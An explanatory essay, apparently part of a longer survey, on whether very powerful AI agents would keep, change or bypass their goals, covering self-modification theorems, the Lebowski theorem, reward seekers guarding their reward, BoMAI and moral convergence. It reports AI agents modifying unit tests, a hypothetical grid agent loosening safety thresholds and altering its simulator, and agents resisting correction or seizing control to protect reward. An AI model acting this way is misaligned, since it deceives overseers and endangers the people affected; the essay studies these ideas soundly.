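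The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes another argument for fragility, called extremal Goodhart, that does not depend on scarcity. It is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. Two utility functions may agree closely about familiar outcomes but disagree about strange ones. A powerful agent chooses from a far larger set of outcomes, so the one it ranks highest may be no better for us than one picked at random. More power makes this problem worse by adding more strange outcomes to the set.

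The argument works only if the two utility functions differ widely on some outcome the AI can reach. Suppose they never differ by more than 0.01 on any such outcome. However powerful the AI is, its favourite outcome is then at most 0.02 worse by our standards than our own favourite, because we might rate its favourite 0.01 lower than it does and ours 0.01 higher. So it matters a great deal whether "almost the same goals" means almost the same about everything or only about the cases that somebody has checked.

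Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks the differences could well be small. In her view, Yudkowsky's examples show that removing a value entirely is disastrous, but not that getting one slightly wrong is. She points out that a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but AI systems that have learned from many photographs almost never do. She allows that training might accidentally produce a system that hides quite different goals, in which case the comparison would not apply. Another weakness, which she does not discuss, is that producing a typical face is easier than finding the image that scores highest as a face among all possible images. A powerful agent's search for its favourite outcome is more like the second task.

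Grace also points out that people's values differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse for you than some other person in charge. Carlsmith concludes that if extreme power magnifies every small difference in values, most humans may be like paperclip maximisers to each other. For example, some utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while others care only about reducing suffering. They agree on a lot today, but with enough power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of humans would do far better than paperclips, and he takes this as a reason to examine the argument more carefully. He mentions that people's selfish desires might saturate, leaving room for their concern for others, and asks whether we could build AIs whose values saturate too.

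Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy them both, so they conflict only if there is too little energy to do both jobs. Suppose there is too little, and that each now cares about both things. Ann gives red a weight of 0.51 and cubes 0.49, and Ben has the reverse. If they value each job in proportion to how much of it gets done, Ann would spend all the energy on painting and Ben would spend it all on cutting. They would make opposite choices because of a 0.02 difference in weights, but each would rate the other's world at 0.49 and their own at only 0.51. If the value of each job instead rose with the square root of the energy spent on it, Ann would put 52% into painting and Ben 48%. But if Ann cared only about red and Ben only about cubes, these diminishing returns would not help, and each would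 get nothing from the other's world.

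## Whether the agent would change its goals or bypass them

The agents discussed so far kept the same utility function however much power they gained. But an agent that can bring about any outcome can presumably rewrite itself too, and some people expect it to use this ability to escape a demanding goal. It could swap the goal for an easier one, or keep the goal and interfere with whatever measures its progress.

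*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of an agent changing its goals. A very intelligent program plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and it receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It finds a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move. It can use this to change its utility function so that every situation is worth 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board.

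### An offer of contentment

Suppose someone offers to give an agent ten paperclips today and make it content in this way from tomorrow. Whether the agent accepts depends on how it judges its own future.

The paperclip maximiser judges the whole future by the goal it has now. Suppose it makes 1,000 paperclips a day and has 100 days left. If it keeps its goal, there will be 100,000 paperclips. If it switches to a goal that 1,010 paperclips would satisfy, there will be only 1,010, assuming that it stops work once it is content. It therefore refuses to switch, because its present utility function counts paperclips and not its future self's satisfaction.

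The reward agent wants its signal to stay high. Suppose the signal is 10 a day as long as the agent does some daily maintenance. If it accepted and became content, it would neglect the maintenance and the signal would fall to 0 from the next day. Its total over 100 days would then be 10 instead of 1,000, so it refuses too. But if a machine did the maintenance, the agent would lose nothing by becoming content. If accepting also raised the signal to 11 from the next day, its total would be 1,099, and it would accept.

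A third agent acts at each moment on whatever goal it has then and considers only the immediate results. If it wants paperclips today, it compares 1,010 with 1,000 and takes the offer, giving up nearly 99,000 future paperclips that it never considered. Without the gift, it would have no preference.

This last agent fits the replacement claim best, but it would drop its goal just as readily if it were weak. It would also have trouble becoming powerful, because nearly every way of gaining power involves putting up with something unpleasant now for a later benefit.

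### What Everitt and colleagues proved

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self is still working towards it. Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into mathematics to find out when it fails. In their model, the agent chooses at each time step both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. It discounts utility from later steps, multiplying it by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

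Let uₜ be the agent's utility function at time t, and hₜ everything that has happened up to the end of that step. A "realistic" agent judges all of its future by its present utility function, so it maximises the expected value of

uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

A "hedonistic" agent judges each step by the utility function it will have by then, so it maximises the expected value of

uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

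Like the realistic agent, an "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function, but it predicts that it will keep acting as it does now no matter how it changes itself.

Suppose the chess program has γ = 0.9 and, by its original utility function, expects 0.6 per move if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 per move once it is content and plays carelessly. If it keeps its goal, the discounted sum is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If a realistic agent changes its goal, it expects 0.6 for the present move and a total of 0.9 for all the careless moves that follow.

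| Type of agent | Value it puts on keeping its goal | Value it puts on changing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps the goal |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |

The hedonistic agent's 10 is the largest possible sum, because no step can be worth more than 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that making itself content is always an optimal plan for such an agent. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it changes itself, so it is liable to damage itself by accident. One of their examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and harms its own computer.

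By the main theorem of *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, if the realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of itself that it chooses will also act optimally by the original utility function, in all the situations it actually meets. It may still rewrite its program, for instance to think faster, as long as this doesn't make it worse at its original goal. The paper describes the good performance of realistic agents as nearly tautological, since they are defined to maximise exactly what the theorem measures. The theorem is still useful because it holds however the agent breaks ties. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only if the change strictly improves its prospects, on the grounds that other changes aren't worth the effort. With absolute power, self-modification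 takes no effort and ties are common, so we can't rely on that reason.

The claim that an agent would replace its goal is most plausible when keeping the goal and dropping it are equally good by that goal's own standard. In Omohundro's argument, the agent's future self is a tool for achieving its goal, and an agent with absolute power has little need of tools. Suppose the maximiser has made the largest possible number of paperclips and sealed them in a vault that will certainly last forever. What it wants afterwards makes no difference to the paperclips, so it might drop the goal and take up chess. But a successor with absolute power could open the vault, and one that ranked all outcomes equally might do so for no reason. The maximiser would therefore choose a successor that would leave the vault alone, or one without the power to open it. The universe would still be full of paperclips, even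 if an observer who met only the chess player could not tell that it used to want them.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. Everitt and colleagues say later work should relax this assumption. An agent that misjudged a change could lose its goals while trying to protect them. The theorem also leaves out how others respond to an agent's goals, and the agent could have a reason to change its goals to win their trust.

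Keeping a goal can also be bad for everyone else. If the designers of a realistic agent gave it the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned more, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning, because otherwise its later versions would pursue different goals.

### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality. Southan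 and colleagues argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because it no longer has the goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

A critic commenting on Southan's online post about the paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* discusses a simplified version of one of the paper's cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and leaves the wall half finished. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never irrational, because on the first day she was working towards her goal and on the second she no longer had it.

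The critic replies that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she can see that she won't get one without the button. A person is irrational about means when she neglects something necessary for her goal, and she can do that well before the failure comes. Someone who wants to catch an early train and doesn't set an alarm has already made her mistake when she goes to bed.

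Southan and colleagues accept this about trains and alarms. They make an exception when the means an agent neglects is keeping the goal itself, because an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to achieve any goal it still has. In the comments, Southan agrees that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He denies only that abandoning the goal is irrational. He says an agent might judge the future by its current goal and still regard failure to achieve that goal as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has it.

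Some human wants do work like this. If you buy a ticket for a Saturday concert, you probably want to go only if you still feel like it then. If you lose interest on Friday, you have not let your earlier self down. But a father who wants his children to be safe would not take a pill that made him stop caring about them, even though he wouldn't mind afterwards.

A utility function can represent either kind of want. Suppose Marian assigns a utility of 1 to a blue wall and 0 to a half-painted one. If she doesn't press the button, her utility is 0 instead of 1, even though she won't care about the wall on the second day. If she also assigns 1 to a half-painted wall that she no longer cares about, pressing and not pressing have equal utility. The paperclip maximiser's function counts paperclips whether or not anyone still wants them, so its goal is like the father's. It has to preserve that goal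 or ensure in some other way that the paperclips get made.

The dispute is therefore about what counts as a goal. Southan defines one as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and several commenters answer that an agent that doesn't mind losing a goal hardly has it. Southan has a point that the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to cover every likely superintelligence, including very alien ones, so its defenders cannot just assume goals like the father's. One commenter suggests that people will probably build AIs with such goals anyway, because humans roughly have them, current AIs seem to have them to some degree, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs without them. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it is no longer an argument from rationality alone.

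Even if Southan and colleagues are right, they have shown only that an agent is permitted to abandon its goals. Southan says explicitly that they don't predict that AIs will do so. The replacement claim needs a mechanism that would lead an agent to abandon its goals, and permission alone does not provide one.

### Frankfurt on choosing what to care about

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had a different worry about agents that are free to choose their own goals. *On the Necessity of Ideals* opens by describing a culture that keeps widening people's options. Technology increases what they can do, while ethical and social limits on what they may do weaken. Frankfurt thought this expansion, which most of us consider progress, could go too far if it extended to our own wills. Davenport, who disagrees with him, summarises the argument in *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*: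 unless each of us discovers some limits to what we can care about, our decisions will be arbitrary and our wills too empty for us to be autonomous.

Suppose an all-powerful agent could adopt any final goals and was willing to drop any it already had. It would need some basis for choosing between them. If it relied on its existing goals, those would determine the choice. If it set those aside too, it might as well pick at random, because it would have complete freedom but no basis for choosing and no particular self to use that freedom.

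Frankfurt thought that the limits we need come from our own wills. In *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love*, he discusses actions that are entirely voluntary, and that nobody forces on us, but to which we have no real alternative. Davenport mentions two of his examples. A mother tries to give up her child for the child's own good and finds that she can't. American officers refuse to carry out the procedure for launching nuclear missiles when they believe the order is not a drill. (Davenport suspects that the officers may just have found it much harder than they had expected.)

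Being able to change a goal is different from not having it, so Frankfurt's argument doesn't show that an agent with absolute power over itself has no goals left. Nothing physically prevents the mother from handing over her child. In the same way, the maximiser could delete its preference for paperclips in an instant, but while it has that preference it won't want to, unless the paperclips would be safe without it. Frankfurt's difficulty arises only for an agent that has no such preference to begin with, or that somehow ignores all its preferences when it chooses new ones. We would have to explain why gaining power should put an agent in that position.

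Davenport thinks people can avoid Frankfurt's difficulty without fixed limits. He thinks we can recognise that something is valuable and come to care about it for that reason, even if none of our existing desires leads us to do so. An all-powerful agent that could do this might adopt a final goal because it was morally right, whatever it had wanted before. But his argument is about how human beings form commitments, and he doesn't claim that every agent capable of planning can form them.

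### The Lebowski theorem

An agent can also bypass its task without changing its goal. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked on Twitter that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero does as little as he can. A blog post, *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, explains the joke with the paperclip maximiser. Turning the universe into paperclips would take immense labour, so the AI would make itself stop caring about them and relax instead.

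The blog post also quotes much the same idea from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. In the novel, a machine too dim to reflect does what it is told, but a clever one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or get out of it. Some of Lem's computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

Bach's claim is reasonable if the AI's final goal is its reward. Suppose the designers of a paperclip factory count the paperclips with a camera and send the count to the AI as its reward signal. The AI could raise the count to a million by making paperclips for a year, or to a billion in a minute by holding a photograph of an enormous heap of paperclips in front of the lens. An AI whose final goal is reward would use the photograph. It wanted paperclips only because they raised the count, so it would be giving up an instrumental goal and keeping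 its final one.

The maximiser would understand that the photograph raises the count, but it would have little reason to use it, because the trick would not produce any paperclips. It might still fool the camera if the designers sent more steel whenever the count was high, and it would then turn the steel into paperclips. The blog post confuses the two cases when it has the maximiser hack its reward to escape from its work, since an agent that wants paperclips has no reason to make itself stop wanting them.

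A defender of Bach could answer that we have no right to assume the AI wants paperclips. The designers can reward only what they measure, and they measured the count, so it is unclear why the AI would learn to care about what they had in mind. It might want neither paperclips nor a high count, only something else that happened to go with reward during its training. The defender might add that it is inconsistent to expect an AI to understand the real purpose of its task well enough never to cheat, yet not well enough to avoid destroying us. But an AI could understand its designers' purpose completely and still not share it. Whichever side is right about the AI's goal, both agree that its behaviour depends on that goal.

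The theorem also depends on the word "harder". For an agent with absolute power, no possible task is harder than any other, so Bach's comparison doesn't apply. The reward agent will hack if that gives a higher signal than honest work, but if both reach the same maximum, it will be indifferent and could end up running the factory. The theorem applies to agents with enough power to reach their reward signal but not so much that every other task is equally easy.

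Some shortcuts don't involve hacking. A paperclip maximiser might stop work if it came to believe that the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many paperclips, since nothing it did could then increase the total. Its designers would feel cheated, but it would have followed its utility function exactly, because they hadn't specified which paperclips to count.

### Why a reward seeker would guard its reward

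An agent that had taken control of its reward signal might have to go to great lengths to stop others from interfering. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) consider an advanced agent based on reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. If the agent could take over the world and neutralise every threat to it, including people, it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. They regard this as "the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

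Suppose the agent's reward signal is at its maximum, and each year there is a 1% chance that people will switch it off for good. Then it can expect about 100 years of reward. If it could reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, it could expect about 10,000 years. An agent that wants as much reward as possible over time would do a great deal to reduce the risk, even though it could not raise its signal any further. It might also have to protect itself from asteroids and, eventually, the death of the Sun.

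The agent would not take the further shortcut of altering its own beliefs so that it felt certain of surviving forever. It would make that decision using its current beliefs, and it expects that false confidence would lead it to neglect its defences and lose its reward sooner. An agent that cared about feeling certain of future reward, rather than about the reward itself, would choose differently.

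The content chess program is harder to predict, because it ranks every outcome equally. Everitt and colleagues think that in the worst case it would aim only to survive and preserve its false success, which could make it very hard to stop. In a milder case it would be indifferent to being shut down. They don't specify which conditions would lead to each case. If the new utility function assigns 1 to every possible future, including those in which the program no longer exists, the program has no reason to survive. Survival is its only goal if the function counts only the moments when it is running. The result therefore depends on the exact wording of the command, which the program itself presumably wrote.

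A small difference in which reward an agent tries to maximise can remove its reason to take over. Cohen and colleagues designed a system called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) to show this. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. It cannot affect the outside world before the door opens, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward, so seizing power would not help it. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would keep doing its task even if it became omniscient and saw exactly how to take over.

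Their proof shows only that the system probably becomes unambitious in the long run, and only if a strong enough penalty applies to models of the world that use a lot of memory. It assumes that a model needs more memory if it takes account of the outside world in a dangerous way. No real computer could run the algorithm. They also consider whether the system might blackmail its operator by threatening damage outside, but they think the operator could make any such threat empty by doing nothing after he left.

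Confining the agent to a room is an important part of the design, and absolute power would defeat it, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could affect the world outside the room. If it still wanted only this episode's reward, it would secure the maximum and let its tie-breaking rule decide everything else. An agent that wanted reward for its whole life would choose an outcome in which its reward signal never fell. The two agents would treat the rest of history quite differently, because the first counts only the reward it receives before the door opens and the episode ends.

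### Reward hacking in real systems

Researchers use "reward hacking" more broadly than Bach did, for cases in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* notes that most examples in earlier research were benign. It also mentions 2026 reports of AI agents that modified unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works, to improve their benchmark results.

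The paper describes a hypothetical case of where the same habit could lead. An electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software for a power grid, and scores it on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because the system shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of cuts. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both changes improve its score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

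In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's mathematical model behind this example, the agent never tampers with its reward function. Its score leaves out much of what people want, as with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot. An incompetent agent with the same reward function would do little harm. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designers have put an enormous amount of information about their preferences into its objective. They also find that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still give valuable results. These are theorems about idealised agents, so we can't infer from them how often real systems cheat.

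An agent might edit a unit test because it wants reward, because it wants the tests to pass or the user to be pleased, or because it is repeating something that worked during training. The altered file would be the same in each case, so a count of how often agents tamper with tests is a poor guide to how many of them seek reward. To distinguish these motives, researchers could convince the agent that nobody will record its score. An agent that wanted only the score would then have no reason to cheat, while one that wanted passing tests would carry on. Researchers could also offer the agent a button that raises its score but makes the tests fail. However, a habit might persist through both experiments, and an agent that suspected a trick might hide what it wanted.

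While these agents are weak, which of the goals they have may not matter much, because someone can restore the file. With absolute power, the agent that wanted its tests to pass could make them pass forever on a computer that nobody used. The agent that wanted a high score would need only the score, while the one that wanted to please its users would still need some users.

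## Whether all powerful agents would come to want the same thing

An agent with no wish to change its goals might change them anyway if great power led every agent toward the same goal. Some people say powerful agents would all create as much happiness as possible or do whatever is morally right, and others say they would pursue power or intelligence for its own sake. On any of these views, it would make no difference in the end whether an agent had started out wanting paperclips or a high reward signal.

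### Uni's argument from unlimited knowledge

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, a user called Uni claimed that unlimited power would make an agent moral. Uni did not expect limited power to do this, and thought that a superhuman AI could easily be more immoral than people are.

1. Unlimited power includes unlimited knowledge.
2. So an agent with unlimited power knows how to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, and how to be the one who experiences it all.
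3. The agent understands that nothing else would make it as happy.
4. So it fills the universe with happiness, whatever its moral standards were before.

Uni adds that this would be the best possible result if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. That is the view that we should bring about as much happiness and as little suffering as we can.

Other commenters were not convinced. One asked whether gaining power would change the values of a person who enjoys the suffering of others. Another suspected that Uni was winning the argument by definition. Uni replied that opponents would have to disprove hedonism or show that an all-powerful being would fail to understand what was best for it. But we could accept that hedonism is true and that the agent understands it, and still reject the argument, because step 4 does not follow from step 3.

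Step 1 is also doubtful. An agent with absolute power must know how to produce any outcome, but it need not know which outcome is morally best. If moral truths can be learned, such an agent could presumably learn them, but it would need a reason to do so.

One way to fill the gap before step 4 is to assume that the agent's final goal is its own happiness. The argument would then work for that agent, but only because of a goal it already had. The paperclip maximiser has no such goal. Suppose it can create either a world with a trillion happy people and no paperclips, or one with a trillion paperclips and no people. It assigns the first world a utility of 0, even though it knows precisely how happy the people would be.

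Alternatively, we could assume that anyone who knows what is best is moved to do it, whatever else they want. Uni's conclusion would then follow, but from the agent's knowledge rather than its power, since a prisoner who knew everything but could do nothing would come to want the same thing.

Uni also suggested that an all-powerful agent could redesign everyone's mind so that nobody objected to what it did. One commenter replied that you could do this if you cared about people's approval and not about the values they already had. Some agents' goals fit that description, but the million-paperclip agent has no use for approval.

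### The argument from moral realism

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, can offer a better version of Uni's argument. They can start from Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, he would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. A mind much cleverer than ours might similarly realise that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It would have to be good at mathematics to take over the world, and it would be strange if it could discover truths about numbers but none about value. Evolution shaped humans to have children, yet we have reasoned our way to moral views that don't help us reproduce.

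But Parfit's man knows that the pain will be his and that it will hurt as much as on any other day, so he does not lack information. Some philosophers therefore distinguish procedural rationality, which includes being consistent and weighing evidence properly, from substantive rationality, which means responding to what there is good reason to do. Greater intelligence plausibly makes an agent more procedurally rational. If we define "intelligent" to require substantive rationality as well, we assume the conclusion.

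The comparison with mathematics has a weakness too. Mathematicians often discover a mistake because it leads to a contradiction, but a false moral view need not contradict itself. The paperclip maximiser's preferences are consistent, so it could check them forever without finding anything to correct.

### Müller and Cannon on reflection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, rely on an agent's ability to reflect, so they don't need it to know everything. They examine a common argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escapes our control would have general intelligence, which is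 like ours but greater. The second premise holds only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has been given.

They compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. In their view, general intelligence includes this ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a young child, for example, can see that winning is not the point and let the child win.

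Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++, which is superhumanly good at achieving its goal of winning at the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to realise that stabbing its opponent would hurt, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can think of robbing a bank wouldn't also ask whether winning is worth it.

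Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligent program could consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list but would not accept all of them as true, since greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false things. One of these thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If utility means games of Go won, this is false, and a clever program will see that. If it means the world's pleasure minus its suffering, the program may well agree that killing everyone would reduce it, but carry on anyway because it cares about winning at Go.

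If the program evaluates whether winning is a good goal, it will do so by the number of games it expects to win, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents would. Häggström agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goals, and thinks it might sometimes do so, but he doesn't expect this to change them very often.

He does describe one case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its final goal. A more powerful AI captures the maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and then destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser obeys because that gets it more paperclips. This is a real change of final goal, but it happens because the maximiser is weak. Nobody could threaten an agent with unlimited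 power, so such an agent would not have this reason to give up its goal.

When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it, Häggström answered that an AI that did so had never really been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals, which is part of what the dispute is about. But even if Lindenfors is right and the AI does switch, its ability to reflect would explain the change, and it could have reflected just as well before it had any power.

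### What would have to be true for morality to take over

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of three conditions: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is, and any such agent that knows what it is will be compelled to act on it. Philosophers disagree about all three. Häggström is sceptical that they all hold but thinks we should take the possibility seriously.

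As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that an objective morality exists, a 50% chance that a very intelligent agent could discover it if it does, and a 40% chance that the discovery would then be enough to motivate the agent. The chance that all three conditions hold is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. If the agent knows everything, the 50% becomes 100% and the total rises to 24%. Giving it unlimited power as well cannot raise the total further, because no amount of power affects whether there is an objective morality or whether knowing about it is motivating.

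If all three conditions did hold, an agent's original goals might still have some influence. Häggström notes that the true morality might allow arbitrary choices between equally good actions. Suppose filling an uninhabited galaxy with paperclips were morally no better or worse than filling it with staples. An agent that had kept a slight fondness for paperclips could then choose paperclips without doing anything wrong.

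We also might not like what an agent that obeyed the true morality would do. If that morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the agent would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best arrangement, so it would probably kill us all. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in case we get to choose an AI's goals. We could keep the Milky Way and let the AI convert almost all the rest of the accessible universe, which would still devote a hundred billion galaxies to pleasure. Müller and Cannon also say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't recommend it.

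### Armstrong's case against convergence

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis, with exceptions similar to Bostrom's. He avoids the debate about moral realism and instead asks what someone would have to believe to deny the thesis.

The denier has to say that there is some goal that no efficient agent could have. Then a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. A wealthy society also could not pursue the goal effectively itself, because it would then count as such an agent. Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature.

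Armstrong then considers the claim that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Many people find this plausible when they imagine rational beings agreeing on morality, but it sounds much less plausible when stated as a claim that all extremely efficient algorithms would carry out the same task. He quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The claim also requires that designers who expected their AI's goals to converge on something they didn't want would try to prevent it and nearly always fail. He also asks why accidents and faulty programming should make AIs' goals more alike when they could just as easily make them more varied.

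Another of his arguments uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connected one to an AI of ordinary human intelligence that wanted paperclips. The weaker AI could ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, and choose the one that led to the most paperclips. Together the two would act as a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence couldn't want paperclips therefore has to say nobody could build an Oracle.

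We can adapt this argument to power. If a machine could bring about any possible outcome its user requested, we could connect it to a simple program that always requests a world with exactly one million paperclips. The combined system would have both absolute power and that goal. Anyone who thinks this combination is impossible has to explain why the machine would refuse the request or why the program would stop making it. The best explanation is probably that such a machine would need to understand the world so well that it would form its own views about what to do. But then its understanding would have changed the goal, and the arguments about knowledge and reflection would apply again.

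Like the thesis itself, Armstrong's arguments mostly concern what is possible. If 99 out of 100 agents ended up with the same goal, agents with other goals would still be possible, but an agent's original goals would be a poor guide to its final ones. He accepts that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents we could actually build. For designers, he sees the thesis mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

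### Convergence on power or intelligence

Some people expect powerful agents to agree about means but not about morality. Some writers call the aims that instrumental convergence predicts "universal instrumental values". Omohundro (2008) says in *The Basic AI Drives* that such tendencies, including self-improvement, will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

Agents may gather the same resources for different purposes, so this shared behavior does not show that they have the same final goals.

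The philosopher Nick Land denies that differences between agents' final goals would last. In his view, the drives that Omohundro identified are the only final goals that matter, since nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating a means to something else. The most important of these is the drive to become more intelligent. He argues that an AI devoted to increasing its own intelligence will defeat any AI held back by some outside goal. He therefore expects, and welcomes, a future dominated by intelligence that improves itself for its own sake.

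His claim about competition has some force. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, which double every year if they are all reinvested. One agent reinvests everything, and the other spends a tenth of what it has on paperclips each year and reinvests the rest. After 50 years, the first agent has nearly 200 times as much as the second. But a patient paperclip maximiser would also reinvest everything, and would start making paperclips only when no rival could catch up. Competition would therefore eliminate impatient agents, but a patient agent could keep almost any goal. Once it had absolute power, it would have no competitors and could spend as much as it wanted on paperclips.

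Land also has an argument that does not depend on rivals. He adapts a well-known thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing would mean putting some fixed value above thought, and that nobody could defend this choice without relying on thought.

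But an agent can rely on something without wanting as much of it as possible. A walker relies on a map to get home, but she doesn't need to collect maps. Whether an agent should take the pill depends on what it wants and what it could do without the pill. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 1,000 paperclips without the pill. With the pill, it could make a million if it still wanted paperclips afterwards, but would make none if it didn't. It should take the pill if its chance of keeping its goal is more than one in a thousand. A weak agent might therefore risk its goals, as Land hopes. But an agent with absolute power can already do anything a cleverer agent could, so it would be risking its goals for no gain.

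### Gathering power after you have it all

If powerful agents all came to want power, it is hard to see what they would do once they had it. Armstrong remarks in a footnote that an AI accumulating power and resources would stop if it found better ways of achieving its goals. An agent with absolute power has no more power to gather, and it has certainly found a better way of achieving its goals.

An agent might want power as a final goal, perhaps because it first wanted power as a means and then came to value it for its own sake. Gaining absolute power would then fully achieve its goal, just as making a million paperclips would for an agent that wanted only a million. The agent would be indifferent between all futures in which it kept its power, so it might fill the universe with paperclips or leave everything as it was.

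Wanting as much intelligence as possible is different, because the goal is open-ended. Yudkowsky says he used to think that everybody should become as clever as possible, as quickly as possible. Then he imagined having infinite computing power and realised that however large a mind he made for himself, he could always make a larger one. He began to ask instead how fast it would be good for a mind to grow. An agent that wanted only intelligence, like Land's, would never have a reason to ask this. Like the paperclip maximiser, it would have no best outcome, but it would cover planets with computers instead of paperclips. So if both agents had unlimited power, we could easily tell them apart.

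### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, takes a position between Land and Yudkowsky. She rejects the claim, which she draws from Land's writings, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She also rejects the strong orthogonality thesis, that creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. She thinks that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about three degrees, which would make them almost aligned, but says it is unclear what question this number would answer.

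One of her arguments is that unintelligent agents have muddled preferences. Suppose an agent prefers paperclips to staples, staples to drawing pins, and drawing pins to paperclips. Somebody could exploit it by repeatedly trading it one item for another it prefers and charging a small fee each time. Agents tend to make such preferences consistent as they become more intelligent. This agent can do so by reversing any one of the three. Its favourite will be paperclips if it reverses the last preference, staples if it reverses the first, and drawing pins if it reverses the second. Becoming consistent therefore changes the agent's values but doesn't determine which values it ends up with. An agent with absolute power may also have less reason to become consistent, because nobody can exploit it.

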